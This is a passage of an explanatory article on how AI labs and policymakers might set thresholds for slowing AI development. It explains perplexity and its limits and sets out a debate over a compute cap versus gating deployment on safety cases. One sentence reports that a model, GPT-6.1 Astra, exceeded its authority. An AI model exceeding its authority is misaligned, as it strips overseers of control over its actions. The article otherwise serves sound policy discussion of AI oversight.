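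To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If it always gave the correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, and a better model would have a lower figure. More generally, for a text of N pieces to which the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, perplexity is

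(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Perplexity takes little computation and is hard to dispute once everyone agrees on the text and how to divide it into pieces. OpenAI has published its progress on this measure, but outsiders can't verify the values because they come from the company's private code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that the values are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous by learning to reason for longer, and a rule based on perplexity alone would not stop it. Perplexity also would not have revealed that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority. A rule would have to rely heavily on the other tests to detect such problems.

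OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. Amodei wants legislation and considers two ways of slowing development. A law could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of new models until safeguards catch up. He prefers the second because it rewards a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap on computing power would slow developers equally, however careful they are.

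Lifland prefers the cap. He doubts that anyone can yet judge reliably whether a safety case is good enough, so a rule that depends on such judgements might let dangerous models through. A cap is much easier to enforce because it relies on counting chips. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how far the science of testing has come. If evaluators can already tell an adequate safeguard from an inadequate one, Amodei's rule lets useful work continue and stops only what is unsafe. If they can't, it stops the developers who write the least convincing documents, whether or not their models are safe.

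Neither kind of law exists yet, and competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei therefore thinks that some forms of coordination will need government support. Altman argued in September that laboratories could give the public more assurance without waiting for an exemption or a new law. That is true of measures a company can take alone, such as publishing its own stopping rule before the next training run. A joint halt is different because the companies would be agreeing to hold back their products.
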